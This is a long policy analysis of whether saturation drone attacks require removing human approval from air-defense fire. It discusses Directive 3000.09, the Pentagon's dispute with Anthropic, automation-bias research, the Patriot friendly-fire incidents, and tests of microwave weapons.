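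A base under threat would normally have somebody on watch, so sleeping troops don't rule out human approval. The laser's firing rate may also limit the defense more than human approval does. If the laser needs 5 seconds to destroy each drone and has five minutes in total, it can destroy 60. One operator who takes 15 seconds per approval would reduce that to 20, but three operators could approve shots as fast as the laser can fire them. If 300 drones attacked, 240 would get through even with fully automatic fire.

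The scenario favors Michael more if the base has five such lasers. Together they could stop all 300 drones, but only if 15 operators approved targets without pausing, and few bases would keep that many people at their screens all night.

Michael's other example is Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, which would put some of its weapons in space. He wants it to hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch. AI might tell the missile from decoys and choose a weapon. He considers automatic fire a low risk there because the system would be shooting in space at something that is attacking it. That reasoning applies less well to an air base, where friendly drones, helicopters and jets may share the airspace with the attackers.

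### The dispute with Anthropic

Michael used both scenarios in negotiations with Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. The military had built Claude into classified systems, and Anthropic did not want its technology used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Michael says the company offered him separate exceptions for the hypersonic missile and the drone swarm.

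He turned down this approach, saying he couldn't predict every use the military might have for AI over the next 20 years. He wanted permission for all lawful uses instead. He also says Anthropic suggested he call whenever he needed another exception, an account the company has called "patently false."

Anthropic replied that current AI is "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. It also said it had never tried to place ad hoc limits on the military's use of its technology. In early March 2026 the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk, which cut off its defense work, and Anthropic vowed to sue. Michael said Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms.

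By Michael's own account, the two sides mostly agreed about the sleeping base but disagreed about who should decide the next case like it and how reliable the AI has to be. A shortage of time doesn't make a machine better at recognizing a friendly drone. But if nobody could respond in time, a commander might reasonably accept a mediocre system over none, provided that nothing friendly was in the air.

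It is also unclear from the scenario why base defense would need a model like Claude, since C-RAM and Phalanx can fire automatically without one. Michael may have had a broader role in mind, since he told senators in May that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management" and "directing interceptions," according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*.

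### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The current directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected, while an autonomous weapon selects its own. An autonomous weapon counts as operator-supervised if its design lets operators stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. These categories underlie the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop," but the directive uses neither phrase. It also doesn't require a human in the loop, but a Pentagon official cited it as evidence that a human operator "has always been in the loop," according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

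It does require designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the United States told the United Nations in 2016 that this standard was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the circumstances. A commander can exercise judgment by approving each shot or by deciding where and when to switch on an automatic gun.

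The directive also requires a weapon to keep its engagements within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for input. Operators need a clear way to switch its functions on and off. The armed forces must test it under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and lawyers must review it. Designers must reduce unintended engagements to an acceptable level, but the directive explicitly doesn't require them to eliminate the risk by making a weapon that never fires.

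The directive also allows an operator to select a discrete group of targets, such as forty tracks marked on a screen, but choosing a type of target, such as a particular model of aircraft, is too general to count as selecting a target. A computer that fires at every Shahed in an area is therefore an autonomous weapon, even if a commander approved that rule.

Even a discrete group of targets can become hard to define. Just Security gives the example of a commander who sends drones against a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then search for the individual tanks. An air-defense crew would have the same problem if forty approved tracks split up and mixed with new arrivals.

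None of this requires a human to approve each target. Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the 2023 revision, said at the time that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

### The exemption for saturation attacks

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. Michael, as under secretary for research and engineering, is one of the three who approve development.

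The directive waives this review for operator-supervised weapons that protect bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against "time-critical or saturation attacks." The weapon may select only equipment as targets, not people. A network of guns or interceptors can qualify even if it is some distance from the base it protects.

Two further exemptions from the review matter for drone defense. One covers supervised weapons that protect remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels. The other covers autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which seems to include many jammers. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for other systems if the military need is urgent.

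The exempt weapons still have to meet the rules on testing, law and human judgment. They also need a supervisor. The exemption wouldn't apply to the sleeping base if everyone there were asleep, because nobody could stop the laser, but it probably would if one operator were awake and watching.

However, the directive doesn't say how much time that operator must have. A laser that destroys a drone every 5 seconds leaves the operator about 5 seconds to veto each shot, too little for a careful check. The weapon could still meet the definition because its design allows the operator to intervene, even if the operator could rarely do so usefully in a raid.

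A commander who wants supervised automatic fire against a mass raid on a base therefore doesn't need a new directive. A new directive would matter more for weapons without a supervisor and for attacks on enemy forces. It might also matter more for Golden Dome, because the exemption covers local defense and an interceptor in orbit may not qualify.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

Pressure for a new directive was building before the president ordered one. At a Senate hearing on May 19, Senator Joni Ernst said the Pentagon was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the existing directive "was not designed to contemplate." Michael agreed that it "absolutely needs updating." His examples were mine-hunting drones in the Strait of Hormuz and Golden Dome's space-based interceptor, rather than defense against drone raids.

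On June 5 Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and required a review every year after that.

The memorandum leaves open how much human judgment the new version should require. It orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to adopting AI, but also to ensure that it is reliable and controllable. It says that companies must not be able to disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, which looks like a response to the dispute with Anthropic.

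Senator Ruben Gallego objected a week later in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also worried that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing an ally's soldiers or civilians, so that the ally would close its bases or airspace to American forces. He asked six questions, starting with how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, and wanted answers by June 26.

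Gallego's concern about manipulation deserves attention, because the coastal defense that Borghoff and colleagues simulated confirmed a forged intruder as real in every run. But human approval alone wouldn't solve the problem, because a person who sees only the forged data can be fooled too.

Horowitz was less worried about the revision. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons and that the current text was flexible enough for new technology. He still thought Congress should codify the human role in decisions about force.

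CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon should be broadened to include software that selects targets and directs other weapons. This would matter in a mass raid, where one program might assign targets to dozens of interceptors. An operator could approve the whole plan with one click, and each interceptor would look semi-autonomous even though the software had in effect chosen every target.

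Three months after the deadline, there is no public sign that the Pentagon has issued the new directive, though it could have done so without releasing the text. On December 2, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) listed the next steps toward a new command for drones and other autonomous weapons, and a revised directive was not among them. The command is due to begin operating by October 2027.

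### What Congress has drafted

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee put its own rules for autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defense bill. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the weapons would have to allow human supervision, provide a way to stop an engagement, and let people take manual control if something fails. The draft would also write the directive's review process into law. It would not require human approval of each target, and it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

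Its provisions on record-keeping are the most useful for the dispute over human approval. Weapons would have to store the data and logic behind each choice of target, and the Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses. Researchers could use these records to compare the mistakes of crews and machines, though they would also need to know what the crews decided. The office that would check the weapons' performance may have trouble doing so, because the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

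The House Armed Services Committee's version, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would require the Pentagon to update its directive and leave most of the details to the department. It also has a section on standards for networked, autonomous weapons that protect against small drones.

Neither draft seems to have become law. *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the later spending bill, still refers to the defense act by its Senate bill number. This is weak evidence that Congress had not finished the act.

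### Faster paperwork

Hegseth has also tried to speed up drone defense by reducing administrative delays. In a memo released on October 2, he told officials to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as an operational risk. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that Hegseth wanted quicker permission to use radio frequencies and a single software approval process that would take days or weeks instead of months.

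Hegseth issued a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance, dated November 5. In it, he tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The correction mostly concerned which lawyers handle the reviews.

As reported, neither version changes who may authorize fire during an attack. Either one could help a base more than automatic fire would if the base is waiting for officials to clear a jammer or an interceptor. But an official who has to report every refusal as a risk may approve equipment that needed more testing.

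### Allies' policies and particular weapons

British policy is close to the American position. The Ministry of Defence said in 2022 that it opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement." It did not require real-time human supervision, and gave the example of a ship attacked by hypersonic missiles, where the ship's defenses might have to fire faster than a person could react.

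NATO's principles for military AI, which the allies adopted in 2021, call for clear human responsibility and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They don't specify who must approve an interception, and each member sets its own rules for its weapons.

Israel and Ukraine do not seem to have published a comparable policy on autonomous weapons, so their positions have to be inferred from officials' statements and from practice. In Ukraine, Hrytseniuk described a human "on the loop," while the defense ministry said a person selected the target and ordered the attack in the June 2026 interceptor test. CSIS says Ukrainian and Russian drone strikes on ground targets involve three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack.

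The human role is often clearer for a particular weapon than for a country. The table applies the American definitions to several systems, including a Ukrainian one that the directive doesn't govern.

| System | What a person does | Category under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| C-RAM in automatic mode | Sets the criteria for fire beforehand and can supervise | Operator-supervised, exempt from senior review when it defends a base |
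| Patriot in automatic mode | The same | The same |
| IonStrike interceptor drone | Can abort an attack or redirect it in flight | Semi-autonomous if the operator selects the targets |
| Ukraine's June 2026 interceptor | Selects a target and orders the attack | Semi-autonomous |
| Golden Dome's planned space interceptor | Not settled, but Michael wants an autonomous element | Probably autonomous, exemption uncertain |

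Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends partly on how a force chooses to use it. Anduril, an American manufacturer, has marketed its Altius attack drone as having an operator "on the loop," but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each attack, according to Just Security. The directive partly addresses this problem by requiring senior review of any weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, unless an exemption applies. A gun turret with an automatic setting would therefore count as autonomous even if its crew always fired it manually.

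## What can replace approval of each target?

People can approve a ranked list of targets, approve fire on a whole raid at once, set rules that authorize fire in advance, or watch an automatic system and veto its mistakes. Each requires far fewer decisions to fire than approving sixty targets separately. But someone still has to make sure that no friendly or civilian aircraft is among the targets, and the options differ mainly in when that person checks and how much they can see.

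### Four arrangements

The table compares the arrangements for a raid of sixty drones.

| Arrangement | What the person knows when deciding | Decisions to fire | Typical error | How to stop fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software ranks targets, a person approves the list | The tracks on the list and the software's labels | 6, with ten drones to a list | Approving a list that contains a mislabeled aircraft | Strike out a line or reject the list |
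| One approval for the raid | The overall picture at that moment | 1, plus any for late arrivals | Including a friendly aircraft among the drones | Cancel the approval |
| A rule on area, altitude, speed and time | The usual air traffic and the expected threat, but no actual target | 1 before the raid, none during it | The rule fits a harmless aircraft or misses an unusual drone | Revoke the rule or let it expire |
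| The system fires unless a person vetoes | Whatever the supervisor can check before each shot | None, but up to 60 checks | The supervisor overlooks a mistake or reacts too late | Veto the shot or switch the system off |

None of these methods recalls an interceptor already in flight unless the weapon itself can abort.

A list saves time only if the operator checks each target less carefully. An operator who spends 15 seconds on a list of ten has 1.5 seconds per drone. Checking every line for a minute would take as long as approving the drones one by one.

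If one approval covers a fixed set of tracks, it doesn't cover a light plane that takes off later, but a drone that arrives late needs a new approval. Approving any track that fits a description covers the late drone and may cover the plane too. Even with a fixed set, if a plane crosses the path of an approved drone and the radar swaps their tracks, the approval then applies to the plane.

### How software ranks and assigns targets

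In *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, Palmas (2025) trained software to choose targets in a simulated attack. Four weapons defend three zones of different value against fifty drones. Each weapon has to turn toward its target and recharge for half a second after firing. At each step, the software picks a drone for each weapon, using noisy estimates of the drones' positions and explosive power.

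In reinforcement learning, software tries many actions and gradually favors those that earn a better score. Here, each drone that hit a zone lowered the score by the drone's explosive power times the zone's value. Palmas trained the software for 80 million steps, then compared it with a hand-written rule over 500 simulated attacks. The drones did 52.1 percent of the maximum possible damage under the rule and 40.7 percent under the trained software, about 22 percent less. The software also kept the weapons pointed at a target 67 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the rule.

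The hand-written rule may have been easy to beat. Palmas meant it to favor powerful drones close to important zones. But the published formula divides a drone's distance to each of the three zones by that zone's value and radius, then adds the results. A distance to the least valuable zone therefore counts ten times as much as the same distance to the most valuable one, which is the opposite of what a defender would want.

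Palmas says the software is "not intended to operate as a fully autonomous controller". It would give operators a ranked list of targets to approve or change. But the simulated attack leaves no time for this. The drones start about 125 meters from the centers of the nearest zones, so at their top speeds of 10 to 30 meters per second, a direct flight takes 4 to 13 seconds. An operator who needed 15 seconds to approve a list would be too late to stop the first drone. The list would be more useful with several minutes of warning.

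When the defenders are interceptor drones, the software also has to decide which interceptor should chase which attacker. Pandey and Muniraj (2026), in *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty*, break this into four steps:

1. The software scores each attacker it has detected. The score combines the time until the attacker reaches the protected zone, its distance from the zone, its chance of breaking in soon, and its apparent importance in the swarm's communication network.
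2. For every pair of interceptor and attacker, it estimates how long the interception would take. A pair gets a prohibitive cost if the interceptor would arrive too late.
3. It looks for the set of pairs with the best balance of short flights and urgent targets, with at most one interceptor per attacker.
4. It repeats the process as the picture changes, but limits switching because an interceptor that keeps changing targets wastes time.

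The part of the score for urgency is

R = 1 / (1 + βT)

where T is the time until the attacker reaches the zone and β sets how quickly urgency falls with distance in time. If β is 0.1 per second, an attacker 10 seconds away scores 0.5 and one 40 seconds away scores 0.2.

An invented example shows why the third step matters. Interceptor A can reach drone 1 in 10 seconds and drone 2 in 20. Interceptor B needs 15 seconds to reach drone 1 and 60 to reach drone 2. A rule that always assigns the quickest pair first sends A to drone 1, which leaves B with a 60-second flight to drone 2. Sending A to drone 2 and B to drone 1 completes both interceptions within 20 seconds. If drone 2 is 40 seconds from its target, only the second plan stops it.

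In Pandey and Muniraj's simulations, six interceptors facing ten attackers stopped 99.9 percent of them with perfect sensors and 85.6 percent with unreliable ones. In separate tests, the full system kept every attacker out in 23 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when it assigned interceptors by a simple greedy rule. People would struggle to work out these assignments by hand during a raid, so it makes sense to give the job to software.

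But neither simulation includes a friendly aircraft. The software treats every object it tracks as an attacker and computes only which to engage first and with what. A light plane close to the protected site could rank near the top of the list, because closer objects score higher. The person who approves the list would have to notice the mistake.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on what a machine proposes. It can lead an operator to approve a shot at a mislabeled aircraft (an error of commission) or to ignore a real drone because the software raised no alarm (an error of omission).

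*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested errors of commission by comparing 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The public's answers came from an earlier study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of a pictured aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was sometimes wrong.

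In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to follow wrong advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public did so in 9 percent. Those percentages are based on all such trials, including ones in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public.

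Training may explain part of the gap, but the cadets were also better at the task. They got 77 percent right in practice, while the public got 52 percent, barely better than guessing. Cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser supposedly was, changing their answers almost twice as often when it was described as extensively tested.

People can also trust a machine too little. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure probably overstates their distrust because, judging by the number of trials, it seems to include people who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. A clearer, real case occurred in 1988, when the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes rejected the Aegis system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot the plane down.

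The experiment may understate the danger of approving a machine's list. Participants gave their own answer before seeing any advice, whereas an air-defense operator often sees the software's label first. Asking operators to judge a track before showing them the label might help, but doing this for every track would take as long as approving each target individually.

Other research gives some reason to expect less bias from trained crews. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their real jobs. Many of the studies that found bias used paid online workers, who had little reason to check the advice carefully.

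Expertise doesn't always help. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a study in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones. Reliable software can also make people less careful. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation-bias errors when the software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A raid could create the same problem, since the software may identify sixty drones correctly before it misidentifies a plane.

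An organization can encourage this bias, as the U.S. Army did in Iraq in 2003. According to CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Army guidance made automatic engagement the Patriot's default mode, and training relied on rote drills. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, which leaves firing to the crew, and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified track.

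### A light plane near an airport

A rule that authorizes fire in advance avoids hurried approvals, but it has to separate drones from everything else in the sky. Suppose a power station stands 8 kilometers from a small civilian airport. From midnight to 4 a.m., the commander authorizes automatic fire at anything within 10 kilometers of the power station that flies below 1,000 meters at 120 to 220 kilometers per hour and returns no military IFF reply. The figures in this example are invented.

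The rule fits a propeller-driven Shahed, but it also fits a light plane that is preparing to land. The plane is flying at 130 kilometers per hour at a height of 400 meters and carries no military IFF.

Raising the minimum speed to 150 kilometers per hour would not reliably spare the plane, because a radar measures speed over the ground, which depends on the wind. In a wind of 30 kilometers per hour, a drone that flies at 170 through the air covers only 140 over the ground when it heads into the wind, so it falls below the minimum. A plane circling to land flies part of the way with the wind behind it, which raises its speed over the ground to 160, and the defense would fire on it.

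Bode and Watts describe the same difficulty in *Meaning-less Human Control*. Air-defense software looks for a range of possible threats, and narrowing that range makes the software more likely to miss a real one.

A restriction on location would work better here. The commander could require separate approval for each target inside the corridor that planes use to approach the runway. If six of the sixty drones crossed the corridor together, checking each for a minute would take six minutes of operator time. Two operators could finish within a five-minute decision window, whereas checking all sixty drones that carefully would take twelve operators. The main weakness is that an attacker who learned about the corridor could send more drones through it.

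Closing the airport would also help, but the commander would have to know that every plane had landed before the rule took effect. Gettysburg's crew was wrong about whether every plane had landed. An expiry time matters too, because a rule that stayed in force until morning could endanger the first flights of the day.

Under a veto, the plane's safety depends on whether the supervisor checks it in time. Suppose the plane and all sixty drones appear together and the system starts firing after 30 seconds. A supervisor who needs 15 seconds per check can examine two of the 61 tracks before the first shot. If they pick tracks at random, they have about a 3 percent chance of checking the plane by then. Software could improve those odds by putting the tracks most likely to be harmless at the top of the screen, instead of the most dangerous ones.

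### When control is only nominal

Bode and Watts argue that air-defense operators can formally keep the final decision while losing any real ability to make it. As software takes over more tasks, operators shift from controlling the weapon to monitoring it. They may have too much to follow, or so little to do that their attention drifts. Either way, they lose track of the situation and of how the software reaches its conclusions. When the software makes a mistake, they may have only a few seconds to notice the error and intervene.

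The 2003 Patriot shootdowns are one of their main examples. The Army knew that the system sometimes misclassified tracks but had not explained this properly to the operators. The crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute to decide, long enough for several quick approvals, but lacked the information and experience to question the software. Two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in that campaign destroyed friendly jets.

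A legal requirement for human approval may not prevent this. Since 1987, American law has required an "affirmative human decision" before ballistic missile defenses use lethal force. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, wrote that in practice the requirement could mean little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station".

Bode and Watts studied incidents that ended in disaster, so their cases show that human control can exist in name only, but not how often this happens. They consider control meaningful only if operators understand how the system chooses targets, understand the situation, and can question the system's choices. An operator who approves sixty targets one by one without meeting these conditions has no more real control than a supervisor with a veto.

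Others reply that people can exercise control before the shooting starts. On Aegis warships, the commander chooses among "doctrines", preset instructions for what the system may do by itself. Under one doctrine, the system alerts sailors to a threat and leaves the firing to them, while under another it fires automatically at threats that meet set conditions unless somebody stops it. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* argues that choosing a doctrine is itself human judgment, "deliberate, recorded, and performed at human speed".

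*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes "advance control directives" as a basis for moral and legal responsibility for what an autonomous weapon later does. *Synthesized Command & Control* proposes building the commander's intentions and limits into the software, so that control doesn't depend on occasional human intervention. According to the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?*, the law already binds a commander who uses a drone swarm exactly as it binds one who orders an artillery strike.

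Bode and Watts answer that air-defense systems already have limits on targets, place and time, and that these limits can fail. The Patriot's criteria for recognizing radar-seeking missiles covered many types from around the world, rather than the threat known to exist in Iraq, and the Tornado matched them. But this example also supports relying on limits set in advance, because somebody could have spent weeks narrowing and testing the criteria before the war, whereas the crew had a minute to decide.

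People can therefore have real control by setting rules in advance, but only over situations that somebody foresaw. The three conditions are also a good test for the person who writes the rule. A commander who knows the airport's approach path and has tested the rule against a month of recorded flights has more control over what happens to the light plane than a supervisor facing 61 tracks. That advantage shrinks if the attackers change their behavior during the raid or a plane appears where none normally flies.

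After the 2003 shootdowns, the Army required Patriot crews to get specific authorization from the Air Force before firing. Hawley wrote that this "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles leave so little time. A narrower rule could have kept automatic fire for ballistic missiles and required authorization for everything else. But a reporter who was with Patriot batteries during the war said the system had also labeled friendly aircraft as ballistic missiles, so even that rule could have let Patriot fire on friendly aircraft.

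## Does saturation require removing human approval?

Saturation usually doesn't require removing human approval. In recent wars, most defenders ran short of radars, launchers, crews or interceptors before they ran short of time to approve fire. But a small crew can't approve each target in time when many drones reach it within seconds of each other. Automatic fire is least dangerous in such a raid if no friendly aircraft are nearby.

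### Which limit comes first

A defense can engage only as many targets as its scarcest resource allows. If each target takes one shot, then

targets engaged ≤ min(D, kW/s, L, A)

where D is the number of drones detected in time, kW/s the number that k operators can approve in W seconds, L the number of shots the launchers can fire in that time, and A the number of interceptors in stock.

Suppose sixty drones attack and the radars detect fifty of them. Two operators, each taking 15 seconds per approval, can approve forty engagements in five minutes. The stock is 100 rounds, but the launchers hold only 24, so the crew can engage 24 drones whether or not a person approves each one.

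Skeptics think most real defenses are in this position, and some people who favor automation partly agree. Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, speaking as head of the Pentagon's joint missile defense command, wanted systems that could identify a threat, pick an interceptor and fire without a human. But he considered it more important to add sensors, intelligence and people, according to Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says* (2025).

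Ukrainians describe similar shortages. By April 2026, buyers had claimed every radar Ukraine would produce that year, according to Euromaidan Press' *Air defense wants to intercept 95% of Russian weapons* (2026). A sergeant said that interceptor crews "aren't very effective when you don't have radar." Group 12, an anti-drone unit, said in March that even with enough interceptors, much depended on personnel, training, radars and target designation, Militarnyi's *Ukraine’s Air Defense Units Have Filled the Shortage of Interceptor Drones* (2026) reported. Against ballistic missiles, the shortage is still of interceptors, and RUSI's *Ukraine's shortage of ballistic missile interceptors* (2026) describes world stocks as largely used up.

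Advocates of automatic fire can reply that when a defender fixes one shortage, another becomes the limit. If the launchers in the example held 48 rounds, the two operators could approve firing only 40 of them.

In at least one documented case, a human decision also came too late. On October 18, 2023, two drones attacked al-Tanf, the American outpost in Syria. The crew's procedure required visual identification before firing, which "took too long to establish," and the first drone hit the base, according to Pettyjohn and Campbell. The crew destroyed the second. Only two drones attacked, so the cause was a slow procedure rather than saturation.

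Something similar may happen in Ukraine. Taras Chmut, a Ukrainian military analyst, has said ground crews sometimes don't get clearance to shoot at Shaheds, according to Euromaidan Press' *There are no good hands anymore* (2026). But commanders might withhold clearance on purpose, for example to protect friendly aircraft.

An American brigade that defended eight bases in the region sped up its decisions without removing human approval. Its crews stopped waiting for a camera image and switched to procedural identification, which is based on an object's location, course, altitude and speed. Between October 2023 and February 2024, the brigade shot down 93 of about 115 drones. Its soldiers did everything by hand, taking 30 seconds to two minutes per drone.

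The soldiers called early detection their biggest obstacle. Most of their radars had a range of only 4 miles, while the best had a range of 12. Against a Shahed flying at 115 miles per hour, the extra 8 miles give about four more minutes, enough for sixteen approvals at 15 seconds each.

Pettyjohn and Campbell still warn that this manual, one-at-a-time process "will fail against larger attacks." The largest attack in the brigade's record was too small to test that warning, with five Shaheds arriving 15 minutes apart. Approving fire on them would have taken less than 2 percent of one operator's time.

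### More operators

If slow drones leave minutes to decide, several people can approve targets in parallel. A writer for The Cove, an Australian Army website, advocates automatic fire but accepts that some engagements leave "more than sufficient time" for a human decision.

The operators may not need to be specialists. Most of the soldiers who shot down drones for the American brigade had other jobs in the Army, and three of them destroyed 28 drones in total.

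Remote piloting should let a Ukrainian interceptor crew cover up to 100 kilometers of front instead of 20, according to Militarnyi. People who only approve targets could work remotely too, and one center could serve many bases.

Sharing operators among bases would save a lot of staff. Keeping one seat filled around the clock takes about four people working 40-hour weeks. Keeping twelve operators on duty, enough to check sixty simultaneous drones carefully in five minutes, therefore takes about 50 people per base, or 500 for ten bases. If the enemy can attack only two of the bases at once, a shared center with 24 seats could protect all ten with about 100 people.

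The saving disappears if the enemy attacks all ten bases at once, and a remote operator is useless if the enemy cuts the link. Training is another obstacle. Euromaidan Press describes Ukrainian courses that stall because they are too narrow or the instructors are inconsistent. In one case, trainees didn't want to continue because they feared that the army would send them to the front or that other units would poach them.

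Adding operators is a harder solution when many drones arrive at once. Pettyjohn and Campbell ran a tabletop exercise about a war over Taiwan in which a coordinated swarm of about 220 small drones attacked American marines. If approving fire on each drone took 15 seconds, the marines would need 11 operators to approve every shot within five minutes and 110 to do so within 30 seconds.

Faster drones have the same effect. Russia launched 1,400 jet-powered ones between January and mid-June 2026, compared with 180 in all of 2025, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine’s drone hunters can’t keep up with Russia’s fastest drones* (2026).

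### Automating everything except the choice

Operators spend much of their time on work that requires little judgment. The American crews' radar software dated from the 1990s, and firing an interceptor could take up to 14 menus and clicks. At one second each, those steps would take 14 seconds per shot, almost as long as the approvals in these examples.

A formula from computing, known as Amdahl's law, gives the possible gain. If software takes over a fraction f of the time an operator spends on each target, the operator can handle

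1 / (1 − f)

times as many. Suppose a target takes one minute, of which 45 seconds go to comparing screens, choosing a weapon and entering commands. Automating those 45 seconds lets the operator handle four times as many targets, or twenty in five minutes instead of five. A person still chooses every one, as in Ukraine's interceptor test of June 2026.

Grigoraș and Mușat (2025), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into C-UAS Systems to Match the Modern Warfare Advancements*, propose a version of this for ground-based air defense. AI would help find and identify aircraft, but a person would make the final decision on which are hostile. The system would then choose weapons and engage the confirmed targets, several at a time, so confirming an aircraft as hostile would in effect approve firing on it. They would also consider fully autonomous fire when the weapon poses little risk or the threat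 is severe.

Advocates reply that the human decision becomes the bottleneck once the other steps are fast. AI can cut the time for earlier steps to almost nothing, but the cycle still runs at "augmented human speed, but human speed nonetheless," according to The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*. The article limits this argument to a specific class of decisions and supports leaving most others to people.

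The arithmetic supports those who would remove human approval, since the last 15 seconds of delay can be eliminated only by removing the person. But the slowest step in the process reduces interceptions only if targets arrive faster than it can handle them. An operator who can approve twenty targets in five minutes isn't holding back a launcher that has eight missiles and takes 18 minutes to reload.

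### One approval for many drones

Some weapons can disable a whole group of drones at once. A high-power microwave weapon emits a pulse of electromagnetic energy that disrupts or damages the drones' electronics. In the simplest form of group approval, one person could approve a single pulse against dozens of drones.

In the best-known test, on August 26, 2025, at Camp Atterbury, Indiana, the American company Epirus aimed its Leonidas weapon at 49 quadcopters, and all of them went down. Axios, the only news organization present, reported the result in *Electromagnetic weapon zaps drone swarm in seconds* (2025). Epirus (2025) says that a single pulse brought down all 49, and that Leonidas disabled all 61 drones flown that day.

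Several other tests have taken place. Scoles's *The Pentagon is testing lasers and microwaves to stop drone swarms* describes an Army prototype based on Leonidas. British soldiers used a similar weapon in Wales, according to *British Army uses radio waves to down drone swarms*, an official account by Defence Equipment & Support. Hall's *British army successfully shoots down swarms of drones with energy weapon* gives the size of the swarms. The French company Thales reported a later British trial, covered in Army Recognition's *UK Tests Thales RapidDestroyer Radio Frequency Weapon That Downed 80 Drones* (2026).

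| Test | Drones disabled | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Leonidas, Indiana, August 2025 | 61 of 61, including 49 at once | The maker, with Axios present for the 49 |
| Army prototype, New Mexico, June 2026 | 12 of 12 | Scoles |
| British demonstrator, Wales, 2025 | More than 100 over all trials, including two swarms of eight in one engagement | The British defense ministry |
| Upgraded RapidDestroyer, England, 2026 | 80 | The maker |

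The results are impressive, but nobody in these tests was trying to defeat the weapon. Epirus invited the audience in Indiana and says it "optimized" the event for people watching in person. Pettyjohn and Campbell report that other counter-drone prototypes easily beat imitation enemy drones in the United States and then failed against real Iranian ones in the Middle East.

Success against quadcopters also doesn't show that a microwave weapon can stop a Shahed. Pettyjohn and Campbell credit these weapons with stopping swarms in the Pentagon's two smallest size classes, which go up to 55 pounds, and a Shahed weighs about eight times that. A winged drone may also glide on toward its target after its electronics fail, whereas a quadcopter falls.

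Range is the other main weakness. The British weapon reaches about 1 kilometer, and Epirus claims up to 2 for its newer model, according to Militarnyi's *Leonidas*. A drone covers 2 kilometers in 40 seconds at 180 kilometers per hour and in 14 seconds at 500. An operator who needs 15 seconds to approve a pulse would be too late if they waited until the faster drones were within range, so they would have to approve it before then.

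The short range also determines how many approvals the weapon saves. If sixty drones arrive evenly over ten minutes at 180 kilometers per hour, only about four are within 2 kilometers at any moment, so stopping them all takes about fifteen pulses. If all sixty arrive together, one pulse might be enough if they all fly into the beam. Microwaves therefore help most when many drones arrive at once, which is also when human operators are overloaded.

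Advocates of automatic fire can still object that nobody should depend on one weapon this close to the target. If the microwave pulse fails, the defender has no time to try anything else. A large air base would need several units, and China will probably harden some of its drones against microwaves.

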